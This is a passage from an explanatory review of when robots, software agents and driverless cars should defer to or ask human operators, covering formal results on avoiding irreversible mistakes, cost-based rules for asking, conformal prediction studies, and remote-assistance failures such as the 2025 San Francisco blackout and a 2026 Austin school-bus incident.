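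5. If a stored situation is close enough, the agent takes the proposed action.

The search in step 4 looks for support for the particular action proposed. For example, a robot that proposes to cross at a dark traffic light needs a similar case in which the mentor chose to cross, and even a hundred similar cases in which the mentor chose to wait wouldn't count.

The weighting limits how often the agent chooses differently from the mentor, and the distance check limits how dangerous each such choice can be. The total regret is at most the number of mistakes multiplied by the largest loss from a single mistake. The researchers choose the distance threshold and the rate of spot checks to suit *T*, so that this product goes to zero as *T* grows without the agent asking at a constant rate.

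If one number describes each situation, the bound on regret shrinks as *T* to the power −1/3, where *T* is the number of steps. The bound on the share of steps on which the agent asks a question shrinks as *T* to the power −1/6. Ignoring constants and logarithms, lengthening the run from a thousand to a million steps reduces the bound on regret from 0.1 to 0.01 and the bound on questions from about 32 to 10 percent of steps.

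### From avoiding catastrophe to earning high reward

A robot can avoid the canal by never leaving the dock, but then it delivers nothing. The guarantee above also compares the agent with the mentor only in situations the agent reaches. If the robot drives into a dead end where even the mentor could do little, its regret doesn't reflect how much better the mentor would have done by going elsewhere.

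Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues therefore compare the mentor's run with a separate run by the agent from the same starting point. If the mentor chooses Heaven and the agent chooses Hell, the agent's regret is *T* − 1, almost the maximum. The agent starts with no prior knowledge of this world, never observes its reward, and gets no resets. The researchers prove that its average regret and its rate of asking can still both go to zero. They believe this may be the first formal proof that an agent can do well and eventually need little help in such a world, even if there are infinitely many possible situations and some mistakes are permanent.

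The proof consists of three reductions, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one. It starts with a learner that is told the correct answer after every step. The first reduction changes this learner so that it asks for the answer only on randomly chosen steps and learns only from those. Asking less often raises the bound on mistakes proportionally. If the original learner makes at most 5 mistakes, a version that asks on one step in ten makes at most 50 on average.

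The second reduction turns a learner that makes few mistakes into one that avoids catastrophe. It adds the distance check, so the agent also asks for help whenever its proposed action has no similar precedent.

The last reduction leaves the algorithm unchanged. Since the agent never observes payoffs, its behavior can't depend on them, and the guarantee against catastrophe holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. The researchers use payoff functions that track the chances of moving into particular states to prove that the agent reaches states about as good as the mentor's. Its actions in those states are also nearly as good. The regret in reward is at most *T* + 1 times the additive regret for catastrophe, which goes to zero, so the regret in reward grows more slowly than *T*.

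### The cost of describing a situation in detail

In this final result, the bounds on regret and on the number of questions both grow as *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of dimensions, or how many numbers describe a situation. The exponent approaches 1 as *n* increases, and an exponent of 1 would mean that the agent never becomes self-sufficient. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the table shows *T* raised to this power for a million steps, and how long a run would have to be for that value to fall to 1 percent of *T*.

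| Dimensions (*n*) | *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)) for a million steps | Length of run at which it equals 1% of *T* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 32,000 | 10^8 steps |
| 2 | 100,000 | 10^12 steps |
| 5 | about 316,000 | 10^24 steps |
| 10 | about 534,000 | 10^44 steps |

The algorithm uses this power to set its rate of random spot checks. With ten dimensions and a run of a million steps, it would ask on more than half of the steps even if every situation were familiar. A robot's camera image contains many thousands of numbers, and even a compact encoding of it usually has far more than ten.

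The increase comes from the number of examples needed to cover a space. With examples a tenth of a unit apart, a line one unit long needs about 10, but a ten-dimensional cube needs about 10 billion. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues note that an earlier result by Ortner and Ryabko, which assumes that every error is recoverable, has the same exponent. The poor scaling therefore seems to come from learning in many dimensions, not from permanent mistakes. An initial set of recorded examples could reduce the number of questions considerably, but the researchers leave that for future work.

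### Where the assumptions may fail

The model assumes that the mentor always answers before the agent acts, and that the situation doesn't change while the agent waits. That assumption is reasonable for a robot waiting on the sidewalk. But a car going 50 kilometers an hour covers about 14 meters every second, so its situation may have changed by the time an answer arrives.

The mentor would also always choose the same action in the same situation, but real operators may disagree with each other or make errors. Since the guarantee is relative to the mentor, an agent with a careless mentor may be just as careless. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes systems should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if nobody can fill this role, perhaps the system shouldn't be used.

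Knowing the policy class is a strong assumption, because nobody has a complete list of the rules a human operator might follow when looking at a street. A broader class is more likely to include the operator's policy but is harder to learn and compute with. For a million steps, one dimension and a VC dimension of only 3, the standard bound allows up to about 69 quadrillion candidate policies. The researchers say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because of this computation.

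The agent also has to observe the whole situation. If a parked van hides a cyclist, a street that is unsafe to cross can look identical to a safe one, so the agent can't distinguish them by measuring the distance between images.

The most serious difficulty is probably measuring similarity. Plaut and colleagues prove that without local generalization, avoiding catastrophe becomes impossible again, even with a simple policy class and smooth inputs. They leave open whether existing detectors of unfamiliar situations measure a suitable distance. The CoinRun experiments give a reason to doubt that they do, because the agent's internal features probably didn't represent the misplaced coin. Two levels that call for different actions could look almost identical to the agent, and it would use the wrong precedent without asking.

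Theorists have also studied learners that can decline to answer and are not assumed to know how their data are distributed. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) studies this setting in a model where no mistake is fatal. It proves that, for any α between 0 and 1, there are worlds in which a learner must have at least about *T*^α mistakes or an abstention error of at least about *T*^(1−α) over *T* steps. Ignoring constants and setting α to 0.1, a learner that makes fewer than about four mistakes in a million steps may have an abstention error of about 250,000.

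A mentor may not be available at all. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues suggest studying agents that learn from bad but survivable experiences, as a person may become more careful about food after serious food poisoning. Their current model doesn't include this kind of learning.

### Reasoning about possible worlds

An agent can use Bayesian inference to update how likely each of a list of possible worlds is as evidence arrives, instead of measuring how similar two situations are. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) uses this approach to design an idealized pessimistic agent. At each step, the agent takes the most likely worlds until their combined probability reaches a chosen level, such as 95 percent. It then looks for the policy whose worst result across these worlds is best.

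The agent decides whether to defer to the mentor by drawing one possible world and one possible mentor policy at random according to its current beliefs, then estimating how well that policy would do in that world. It defers if the estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position, and the probability that it defers goes to zero.

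The safety result covers a broad mathematical class of events that have never happened. For any one of them, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it, even if its designers can't describe the event. The proof uses an imagined world that matches the real one until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever. No observation before the event can distinguish the two worlds, so the agent can't rule out the imagined one while still considering the real one possible. As long as the agent considers the imagined world possible, causing the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or asks the mentor.

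The agent may need to be extremely pessimistic. If it initially gives the imagined world a probability of one in 1,000, it must consider worlds that together account for 99.999 percent of its belief to limit the chance of causing the event to 1 percent. The guarantee also covers harmless and beneficial events, so if no one has ever crossed at a dark traffic light, a very pessimistic agent would probably leave the first crossing to the mentor.

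Cohen and Hutter don't need a measure of similarity, but they assume that the agent's list of possible worlds, which may be infinite, includes the real one. In general, the agent requires too much computation to build. The results on its performance hold only in the limit of infinite time and don't bound how long the agent takes to approach the mentor's level.

Kosoy gets finite bounds by making the problem much smaller, with finitely many states, actions and hypotheses. Each hypothesis describes both a possible world and an advisor's policy. The advisor must never enter a trap and must have at least a small chance of choosing the best action. The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its beliefs and follows the best policy for it. It acts alone only if the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis the agent still considers possible. Otherwise it lets the advisor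 act. Because the advisor never enters traps, an action the advisor might take can't lead into one.

If the agent plans about a million steps ahead, the basic terms in Kosoy's bounds are about 32 delegations and a regret of about 32,000. Both bounds grow with the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5, so 100 hypotheses would multiply them by 1,000. Regret here is the agent's shortfall from the best possible policy, so the agent can end up better than its advisor. The pessimistic agent can also outperform its mentor, but Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues guarantee only that their agent will approach the mentor's level.

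Maillard and colleagues (2019), in *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*, use a different kind of help. Their learner specifies a policy and requests a *roll-out*, a sample of what would happen if it followed that policy. In a large class of worlds with traps, the learner's regret grows only as the square root of *T*, and the number of sampled steps grows as the logarithm of *T*. When *T* is a million, ignoring constants, the regret is 1,000 and the number of sampled steps is about 14. But Plaut and colleagues point out that both can grow in proportion to *T* in the worst case, depending on how harmful an irreversible action can be. The method also requires a way to find out where the policy leads without sending the real robot into the canal, such as an accurate simulator.

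### Searching for catastrophes before deployment

Help can also come entirely before the agent acts. The post *Learning with catastrophes* (Christiano, 2019, first published in 2016) defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that people aren't willing to let it happen even once, such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 miles an hour in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. During training, a judge can examine any record of observations and actions, including an invented one, and decide whether it is catastrophic, but there is no time to consult the judge once the agent is acting.

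With unlimited calls to the judge, engineers would run the agent in every possible environment before each real attempt. Whenever the judge found a catastrophe, they would add that record to the training data with a reward of −1 and start again. Christiano argues that this process eventually ends for a competent learner. But there are far too many environments to search, so in practice he proposes adversarial training, in which a second system tries to create situations that make the agent fail. Real attempts begin only after this adversary has failed to do so a set number of times in a row.

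This avoids the delay of asking a mentor, but the adversary has to find the dangerous situations first. If it never produces a dark traffic light, the agent gets no practice with one. Christiano acknowledges serious problems with adversarial training and doesn't think it can work on its own.

He also assumes that some policy is never catastrophic, whatever the environment does. Rohin Shah objected in a comment that this can't be true if the judge looks only at outcomes, because some environment could produce the bad outcome regardless of what the agent does. The judge therefore has to decide whether the agent decided badly given what it could have known. In Shah's view, the method then aims to prevent only catastrophes the agent could have foreseen. In the Heaven or Hell problem, neither choice of ramp would count as a bad decision, even if the robot ended up in the canal.

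## When should an agent ask a person?

A question takes up an operator's time and delays the delivery, so a robot should ask only when the answer is likely to be worth more than that. Let *p* be the chance that the robot makes an error if it acts alone, *q* the chance that it makes one after asking, *L* the loss from an error, and *c* the cost of asking. The robot should ask when

(*p* − *q*)*L* > *c*

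Suppose the delivery robot at the dark traffic light has a 2 percent chance of making an error alone and a 0.5 percent chance after asking an operator. An error costs $10,000 and a question costs $2. Asking lowers the expected loss from $200 to $50, so the robot should ask. At a routine crossing with a working light, the chances might be 0.02 percent alone and 0.005 percent after asking. Asking then lowers the expected loss by only $1.50, which is less than the $2 it costs, so the robot should cross without asking. These numbers are illustrative, and a company would have to estimate its own.

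A high risk alone doesn't justify a question. If a parked van hides the road from the robot's cameras, an operator who sees only the camera images may know no more than the robot does. In that case *q* is close to *p*, and the robot should wait or find another crossing. The rule also requires someone to put a price on injuries. If a company values a death at $10 million, a $2 question is worth asking whenever it lowers the chance of a death by more than 1 in 5 million.

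The reasoning behind when to ask comes from statistical decision theory, which Raiffa and Schlaifer applied in 1961 to deciding when an experiment is worth its cost. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that people reason similarly in conversation, asking a question when their best available action could turn out much worse than the one they would choose with full information. The penalty for asking can also change over time. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), it rises after the robot asks a question and then falls steadily to a minimum, so that the robot doesn't keep interrupting.

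### When the agent can also refuse

An agent should refuse some instructions rather than ask about them. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) extends the cost rule to a robot that can carry out an instruction, ask about it, or refuse it. The costs below express Derner's preferences, and an operator could choose others.

| Action | Clear instruction | Ambiguous | Impossible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
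| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the robot estimates a 90 percent chance that an instruction is clear and a 10 percent chance that it is unsafe. The expected loss is 2.0 for carrying out the instruction, 1.1 for asking and 3.6 for refusing, so the robot asks. It would carry out the instruction only if the chance that it was clear rose above about 95 percent, and refuse only if that chance fell below 40 percent.

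Derner estimated these chances with three small language models, each run with and without a short reasoning step. Derner combined their answers using a statistical model fitted on household instructions, then applied it unchanged to other robots, including an indoor delivery robot. The system carried out none of the 142 unsafe test instructions. Its costs were significantly lower than those of three simpler methods in all 18 comparisons on household instructions, but in only 9 of 18 on the other robots. The tests used written descriptions of scenes, so they don't show how well the method would work with a camera.

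### Whether models weigh the cost themselves

It would be simpler to tell a model the penalty for asking a question and let it decide whether to ask. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) tests this on a simulated robot arm that has just failed at a task and has to find out why. The robot is penalized 1 unit for a correct repair, 3 for a question and 11 for a wrong repair, because it has to undo a wrong repair and start over. The simulated person who answers is right 80 percent of the time, unhelpful 15 percent and wrong 5 percent.

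A robot whose own diagnosis is right 40 percent of the time should ask, because its expected loss is 5.4 units if it asks and 7.0 if it acts. At 80 percent it should act, because the expected loss is 3.0 if it acts and 4.8 if it asks. The two losses are equal at about 59 percent. That threshold falls to 24 percent if asking a question adds a loss of 6 units, and at 10 units the robot should never ask.

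None of the six vision-language models tested adjusted to the price in this way. Three asked every time, whether a question cost 1 unit or 10, and another asked after only 19 to 29 percent of failures, whatever the price. Their stated confidence was no help in deciding when to ask. One model reported a confidence of 50 out of 100 for every failed grasp, and another reported 100 even when it answered that nobody could determine the cause. These were fairly small open models, and larger ones may do better. Pathak and Krishna recommend basing the decision on how often the model has been right about each kind of failure, rather than on its stated confidence.

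A robot may also be able to get the answer from its own sensors. A simple classifier identified the cause of a failed grasp 99 percent of the time from force measurements in the wrist and gripper, while the best image classifier did so 55 percent of the time. Given the force measurements as a few lines of text, four of the six models beat a baseline that always guessed the most common cause, whereas none had done so from images alone.

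Software agents seem to ask more often when a task is harder, though many of their questions are unnecessary. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 500,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, which asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent of stops), and 13 percent of stops were to clarify a vague request. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users. On information tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0 percent of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8 percent, while no other model asked in more than 5 percent. Of the 609 questions the models asked in total, 24 percent were about something the user had left out and 53 percent were about something the user had already stated. According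 to *CONTRA* (2026), coding agents that decide for themselves when to ask often fail to ask necessary questions.

### Conformal prediction

Engineers can avoid relying on a model's raw confidence by checking it against cases with known answers. *Conformal prediction*, which some of the failure detectors described earlier use to set their alarm thresholds, can also turn a model's probabilities into a decision about whether to ask. With 99 calibration cases and an error budget of 10 percent, it works as follows:

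1. People label the correct action in each of the 99 cases.
2. For each case, the model gives every possible action a probability. The case's score is 1 minus the probability of the correct action, so a high score means that the model thought the correct action unlikely.
3. Engineers sort the scores and use the 90th smallest as the threshold. The position is (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90.
4. In a new situation, the robot scores each action in the same way and keeps every one whose score is no higher than the threshold.
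5. If exactly one action remains, the robot takes it. Otherwise it asks.

If the threshold is 0.8, the robot keeps every action with a probability of at least 20 percent. Suppose that at a crossing the model gives 55 percent to crossing now, 35 percent to waiting and 10 percent to using another crossing. The robot keeps the first two, so it asks the operator whether to cross or wait. If the model had given 85 percent to crossing now, no other action could have reached 20 percent, and the robot would have crossed without asking.

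The method guarantees that the remaining actions include the correct one at least 90 percent of the time, on average over possible calibration sets and new cases. If the new case comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere in a ranking of all 100. It therefore has at least a 90 percent chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case it doesn't exceed the threshold. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but a poor model usually leads to a higher threshold, which leaves more actions on the list and makes the robot ask more often.

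But the guarantee holds only if the calibration cases resemble the situations the robot meets in use, and an unfamiliar situation may not resemble them. If all 99 cases had working traffic lights, the guarantee doesn't apply at a light that is out. The model may be confident and wrong, leaving "cross" as the only option, so the robot doesn't ask. Derner notes that the guarantee does not hold when the domain changes.

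The 90 percent target is an average over all situations, so it doesn't guarantee that the robot will be right at 90 percent of dark lights, even if the calibration cases include a few. If one decision in 1,000 involves a dark light, a robot could be wrong at every one and still meet the target. A stricter target also needs more data. To limit errors to 0.1 percent, engineers need at least 999 calibration cases, because with fewer the method keeps every action and the robot always asks.

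*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a system that uses conformal prediction for robots that plan with a language model. If someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one, the model lists possible next steps, plus "an option not listed here", and gives each a probability. The researchers usually calibrated the system on about 400 examples. For tasks with several steps, they scored each example by the lowest probability the model gave the correct choice at any step, so that the guarantee covers the whole task.

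In one experiment, a real robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, only some of which it had been told. The target success rate was 75 percent. KnowNo completed 74 percent of the tasks and asked for help on 58 percent of the steps. A method that used the same probabilities without conformal calibration completed 72 percent and asked on 72 percent of the steps. With no help, the robot completed 38 percent. KnowNo asked less often than the uncalibrated method, but it still asked at least once in 92 percent of the trials.

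A second robot, in an office kitchen, had a target of 85 percent. KnowNo chose a correct plan 87 percent of the time but completed only 76 percent of tasks, because the robot sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. It asked for help in 67 percent of trials, compared with 81 percent for the uncalibrated method. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee assumes the robot can perform the chosen action and the person answers faithfully. Their calibration and test cases also came from the same source, so the experiments measured how KnowNo handles ambiguous instructions, not unfamiliar situations.

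### Asking for an answer or for a demonstration

An answer is no use to a robot that can't do what the person wants. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, address this with a method called Uncertainty-Aware Policy Steering, or UPS. The robot's policy proposes ten possible movement sequences, and a *world model*, a network that predicts what the cameras will show after an action, predicts the result of each. One vision-language model describes the results in words, and another compares the descriptions with the instruction. It can also choose "none of the above". Conformal prediction then determines which options remain:

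- If one movement sequence remains, the robot carries it out.
- If several options remain, it asks a clarifying question, such as which bin the person meant.
- If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take over and correct its movements. The researchers use these corrections to train a small extra network that adjusts the original policy.

Vision-language models tend to be overconfident when an instruction is vague. The researchers therefore have the model first list what the person might mean, then judge how well each result would fit each meaning. If someone asks the robot to put a block in the hole on their "dominant-hand side", the model has to consider that the person may be left-handed, even if all ten action sequences use the right-hand hole.

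The calibration set had 80 pairs of a starting scene and an instruction, half of them ambiguous, and the target was 85 percent. In the main test, a real robot arm had to put a cup in one of two bins. The researchers compared UPS with Forewarn, which chooses among movement sequences without calibration, and with two ways of collecting corrections for retraining. With HG-DAgger, a person watches and steps in when they choose. With EnsembleDAgger, the robot asks for help when several networks disagree. The table shows the share of successful trials, with 20 trials for each type of instruction.

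| Method | Clear instructions | Ambiguous instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 35% | 35% |
| Forewarn | 80% | 50% |
| UPS with questions, before retraining | 85% | 65% |
| EnsembleDAgger, after retraining | 40% | 50% |
| HG-DAgger, after retraining | 50% | 55% |
| UPS, after retraining | 90% | 80% |

UPS also needed less human effort. People intervened on 6 percent of the steps in the cup task, compared with 10 percent for HG-DAgger and 16 percent for EnsembleDAgger. When the arm had to insert a block into a hole, they intervened on 5, 6 and 26 percent of the steps, respectively. The researchers counted a clarifying question as a single step, which may understate the time needed to answer one.

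Retraining led to four more successes in the cup trials, but also three more wrong actions. Before retraining, the robot acted wrongly in 3 of the 40 trials and correctly asked for help in 6 others. Afterwards, it acted wrongly in 6 trials and never asked for that kind of help. The numbers are too small to tell whether this was chance. The extra successes may justify the extra errors when the robot is handling a cup, but on a road the errors could matter far more than the successes.

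UPS also relies on its world model, and Yuan and colleagues assume that the predictions and descriptions are correct. In an unfamiliar situation, the world model may be wrong too. The test and calibration instructions came from the same set, so these experiments don't show whether the robot would ask at the right time somewhere new.

### Learning from past requests

A robot can also use past experience to learn when help is useful. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained a policy that decides at each moment whether an exploring robot should carry on or alert its operator, who can then mark a point on the map for it to drive to. They trained the policy only on records of 134 episodes in simulated tunnels, where robots got stuck in narrow passages and dead ends, without trying out new alerts during training.

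The robot earned a positive reward for exploring new ground and a much larger one when an alert led to help that got it moving. It lost a point for an alert if the help achieved nothing or if it then made progress unaided. The network also learned to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and with help. These predictions play much the same role as *p* and *q* in the cost rule. In later tests, the robot sent most of its alerts when it was unlikely to progress alone, and it sent more when help was likely to work.

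The researchers first tested the policy in simulation, modeling novice and expert operators on data from 27 people. They compared it with a fixed rule that sent an alert if the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or had found no new ground for 10. With expert help, the learned policy increased the explored area from 199 to 232 square meters and cut the average recovery time from about 71 to 29 seconds. With novice help, the area rose from 190 to 217 square meters and recovery time fell from about 101 to 41 seconds. The robot therefore explored more with the learned policy and novice help than with the fixed rule and expert help.

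To test whether the help itself made a difference, the researchers restarted the simulation from 40 moments, with and without human intervention. The robot explored 7.7 square meters more on average when a person intervened.

Twenty people, most of them novices, then supervised a real four-legged Spot robot outdoors while also checking the objects it had detected. Each person did three ten-minute sessions. The robot explored an average of 569 square meters without alerts, 596 with the fixed rule and 678 with the learned policy. The learned policy also sent fewer alerts than the fixed rule (10.7 per session versus 17.0), and a larger share of them led to useful help (63 percent versus 47 percent). Participants reported the lowest workload with the learned policy, but they didn't trust the robot significantly more. The results for experts come only from simulation, where the operators responded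 immediately.

This approach needs past examples of both successful and unsuccessful help. Collecting them at a road crossing would be too dangerous, as it would be for detectors trained on recorded failures. The reward also measures only exploration, so the policy hasn't learned to ask before doing something dangerous.

### Wording the request

A well-timed request can still fail if the person doesn't understand it. In *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery*, Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues (2026) studied this with an online game in which 62 people wrote requests on behalf of a robot and 178 others tried to follow them. Some of those following the requests, called "experts", saw useful information such as the names of the robot's parts, while "novices" got the same requests without it. Experts succeeded in 76 percent of attempts and novices in 48 percent.

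In one task, the helper had to connect two robot parts with invented names, such as "Vornak" and "Torvin". When a request gave only the names, 89 percent of experts succeeded but only 7 percent of novices did. When it also described what the parts looked like, 94 percent of experts and 58 percent of novices succeeded. These requests came from different writers, so the descriptions may not explain the whole difference. Novices had no way to find out what a Vornak was. In another task, however, they could find a missing room by exploring, and the gap between novices and experts was small and not statistically significant. A request should therefore include whatever the helper can't easily discover alone.

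Language models wrote somewhat more helpful requests for novices, who succeeded 58 percent of the time, although the researchers collected these results separately. Experts succeeded 74 percent of the time. Ekpo and colleagues also tested versions of an earlier method, *inverse semantics*, which chooses the wording most likely to lead the listener to the right action. When a version considered only the task, experts succeeded with 87.5 percent of its requests and novices with 25 percent. When a version also predicted whether a typical listener would succeed, both groups succeeded with 62.5 percent. Each version chose only eight requests, which is too few to tell which is better. If a robot knows who will answer, it could word the request for that person.

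The robot also has to understand the reply. In Pathak and Krishna's experiment, the simulated person at first used the same words as the robot's list of possible causes. When the person answered more naturally, with replies like "it kept sliding right out of the fingers", one model's accuracy after asking fell from 79 to 54 percent and another's from 77 to 48 percent. Two others did about as well as before. Giving the person a short list of answers, as KnowNo does, avoids much of this problem. At the dark light, the robot could send its camera images and ask, "The traffic light is off. Should I cross now or wait?" A message like "unknown signal state" would leave the operator to work out both the problem and the choices.

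The robot should also make clear whether it is waiting for an answer. The system in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) has one command that asks a person something and waits for the answer, such as permission to touch something personal, and another that tells the person something without waiting. It also stores people's answers as lasting preferences so it doesn't ask the same question twice. That works for a preference such as which bin a cup belongs in, but permission to cross at a traffic light that is out may not be safe to reuse when the traffic is different.

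## What happens when the human is slow, absent or wrong?

Asking for help protects people only if someone answers correctly and in time. Driverless taxis are the best-documented case because thousands of them operate on public roads and officials have investigated what happened when the help failed.

### What the car asks and what the agent may answer

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote assistance. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, replied that its staff can advise a truck but can't steer, brake or accelerate it (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). The truck follows a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so. Most of the other companies described similar arrangements.

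A Waymo car starts the exchange by sending a request, which goes to an available human agent trained for that type of question. The agent gives information or advice and then returns to a shared pool. According to Waymo's letter, the tasks range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle, and the agent doesn't watch the car beforehand. A Motional car stops first, then sends a human agent a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The agent can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes in a row to get around a blocked pickup area.

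Because the car still does the driving, it can also delay following advice. In one of Waymo's examples, a human agent suggested a route, but the car waited to take it because a cyclist was about to enter it. Agents also help after crashes. When a Waymo hit a child in Santa Monica, California, an agent called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board.

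Tesla gives its operators more control than Waymo does. As a last resort, they can take over a car that is stationary or barely moving and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour. Waymo has a tool that moves a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but as of February the company had used it only in training.

The table combines the letters with the network delays reported in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, in which Senator Edward J. Markey's office presents his findings.

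| Company | What a remote agent can do | One-way delay in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Approve the car's proposal or suggest another | 100–140, at worst 500 |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another path | 300 to the agent, 80 back |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path, drive slowly as a last resort | Not disclosed |
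| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest paths | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest a path | At worst 333 |

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that the company has about 70 human agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for about 43 vehicles. Waymo's delays in the table are medians. A car going 50 kilometers an hour travels about 2 meters in 150 milliseconds and 3.5 meters in 250 milliseconds.

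The senator's office considers such delays a safety risk and cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can be dangerous when a person steers the car remotely. But the office acknowledges that nobody has established what delay would make remote assistance dangerous. Most of the wait comes from the person, who has to look at the scene and choose an answer. Waymo gives the average total only as "a matter of seconds".

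All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles get help, and Waymo called the figure a trade secret. Without it, the number of remote agents is a poor measure of how much the cars depend on them, since 70 people could be answering a hundred requests an hour or several thousand. Motional did report that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6 percent, but the total number of interactions could have risen or fallen.

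Senator Markey's office also found that Waymo is the only one of the seven companies with agents overseas. About half of its agents work in the Philippines, where they need a local driver's license but not an American one. Markey has asked the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to investigate remote assistance and is working on legislation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

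### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes also ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo says it introduced these checks out of caution early in its deployment, and that they had worked well in smaller outages.

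The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. According to Waymo's explanation, reported by The Voice of San Francisco in its coverage of a March 2026 city hearing, the cars coped at first, but more of them requested confirmation as the outage continued into the evening. The human agents fell behind, and some cars stood at intersections waiting for an answer.

In a filing to its state regulator, Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in the affected area at the peak of the outage. Just over 800 of its cars had entered the area, so each stopped about twice on average. More than 96 percent of the stops ended with the car driving on, and people had to retrieve the remaining cars. A judge reprimanded Waymo for initially refusing to release the number of stops, which it had again called a trade secret.

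At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from cars had also slowed its answers on the hotline. This made it harder for the city to report cars stranded by the backlog.

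Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to leave the streets, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 p.m. and began sending cars to park or return to their depots.

Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The law scholar Bryant Walker Smith also suspected the way the industry handles requests. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he argues that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone would. Some of the stranded robotaxis were blocking others, so staff needed to free certain cars first, which is hard if the system treats each request separately.

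### How a backlog builds up

On an ordinary day, a small staff can serve a large fleet because cars run into difficulties at different times. If each request takes a staff member 30 seconds, 70 people can handle 140 requests a minute, enough for each of 3,000 cars to send one about every 21 minutes.

If 600 cars ask at the same moment, the agents need more than four minutes to answer them all (600 ÷ 140 ≈ 4.3). If each answer took 10 seconds, they would finish in under a minute and a half.

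A blackout also keeps producing new requests, because a car that gets past one dark light soon reaches another. Suppose 800 cars are in the affected area, and each drives for three minutes after an answer before asking again. At 140 answers a minute, seventy human agents need about 5.7 minutes to answer every car once, so each car drives for three minutes and then stands still for 2.7. To avoid a queue, the company would need at least 114 agents working on this one city without a pause.

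If the cars can instead drive for six minutes between questions, they make about 123 requests a minute, which the 70 agents can handle, and most of the waiting disappears. When the agents are near their limit, halving the number of questions therefore cuts the delay by far more than half.

The 30 seconds and the time between questions are assumptions. Waymo's real capacity in San Francisco was probably lower than in this example, because the 70 agents serve several cities and each may answer only the types of request they are certified for. The example also shows that the burden of a question rises sharply when many cars need help at once, although the rule for when to ask treats it as a fixed number. When there is a queue, each unnecessary question delays every car behind it.

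### A wrong answer in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus was picking up students on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo coming from the other direction was the first vehicle to stop, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Three other vehicles passed the bus in the lane next to it.

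A Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle drove by before a human agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind the Waymo did the same. There was no crash.

The car had recognized that it might be looking at a school bus, stopped in a safe place and asked the right question. It might have stayed there if nobody had answered, but the answer it received led it to make an illegal and dangerous maneuver.

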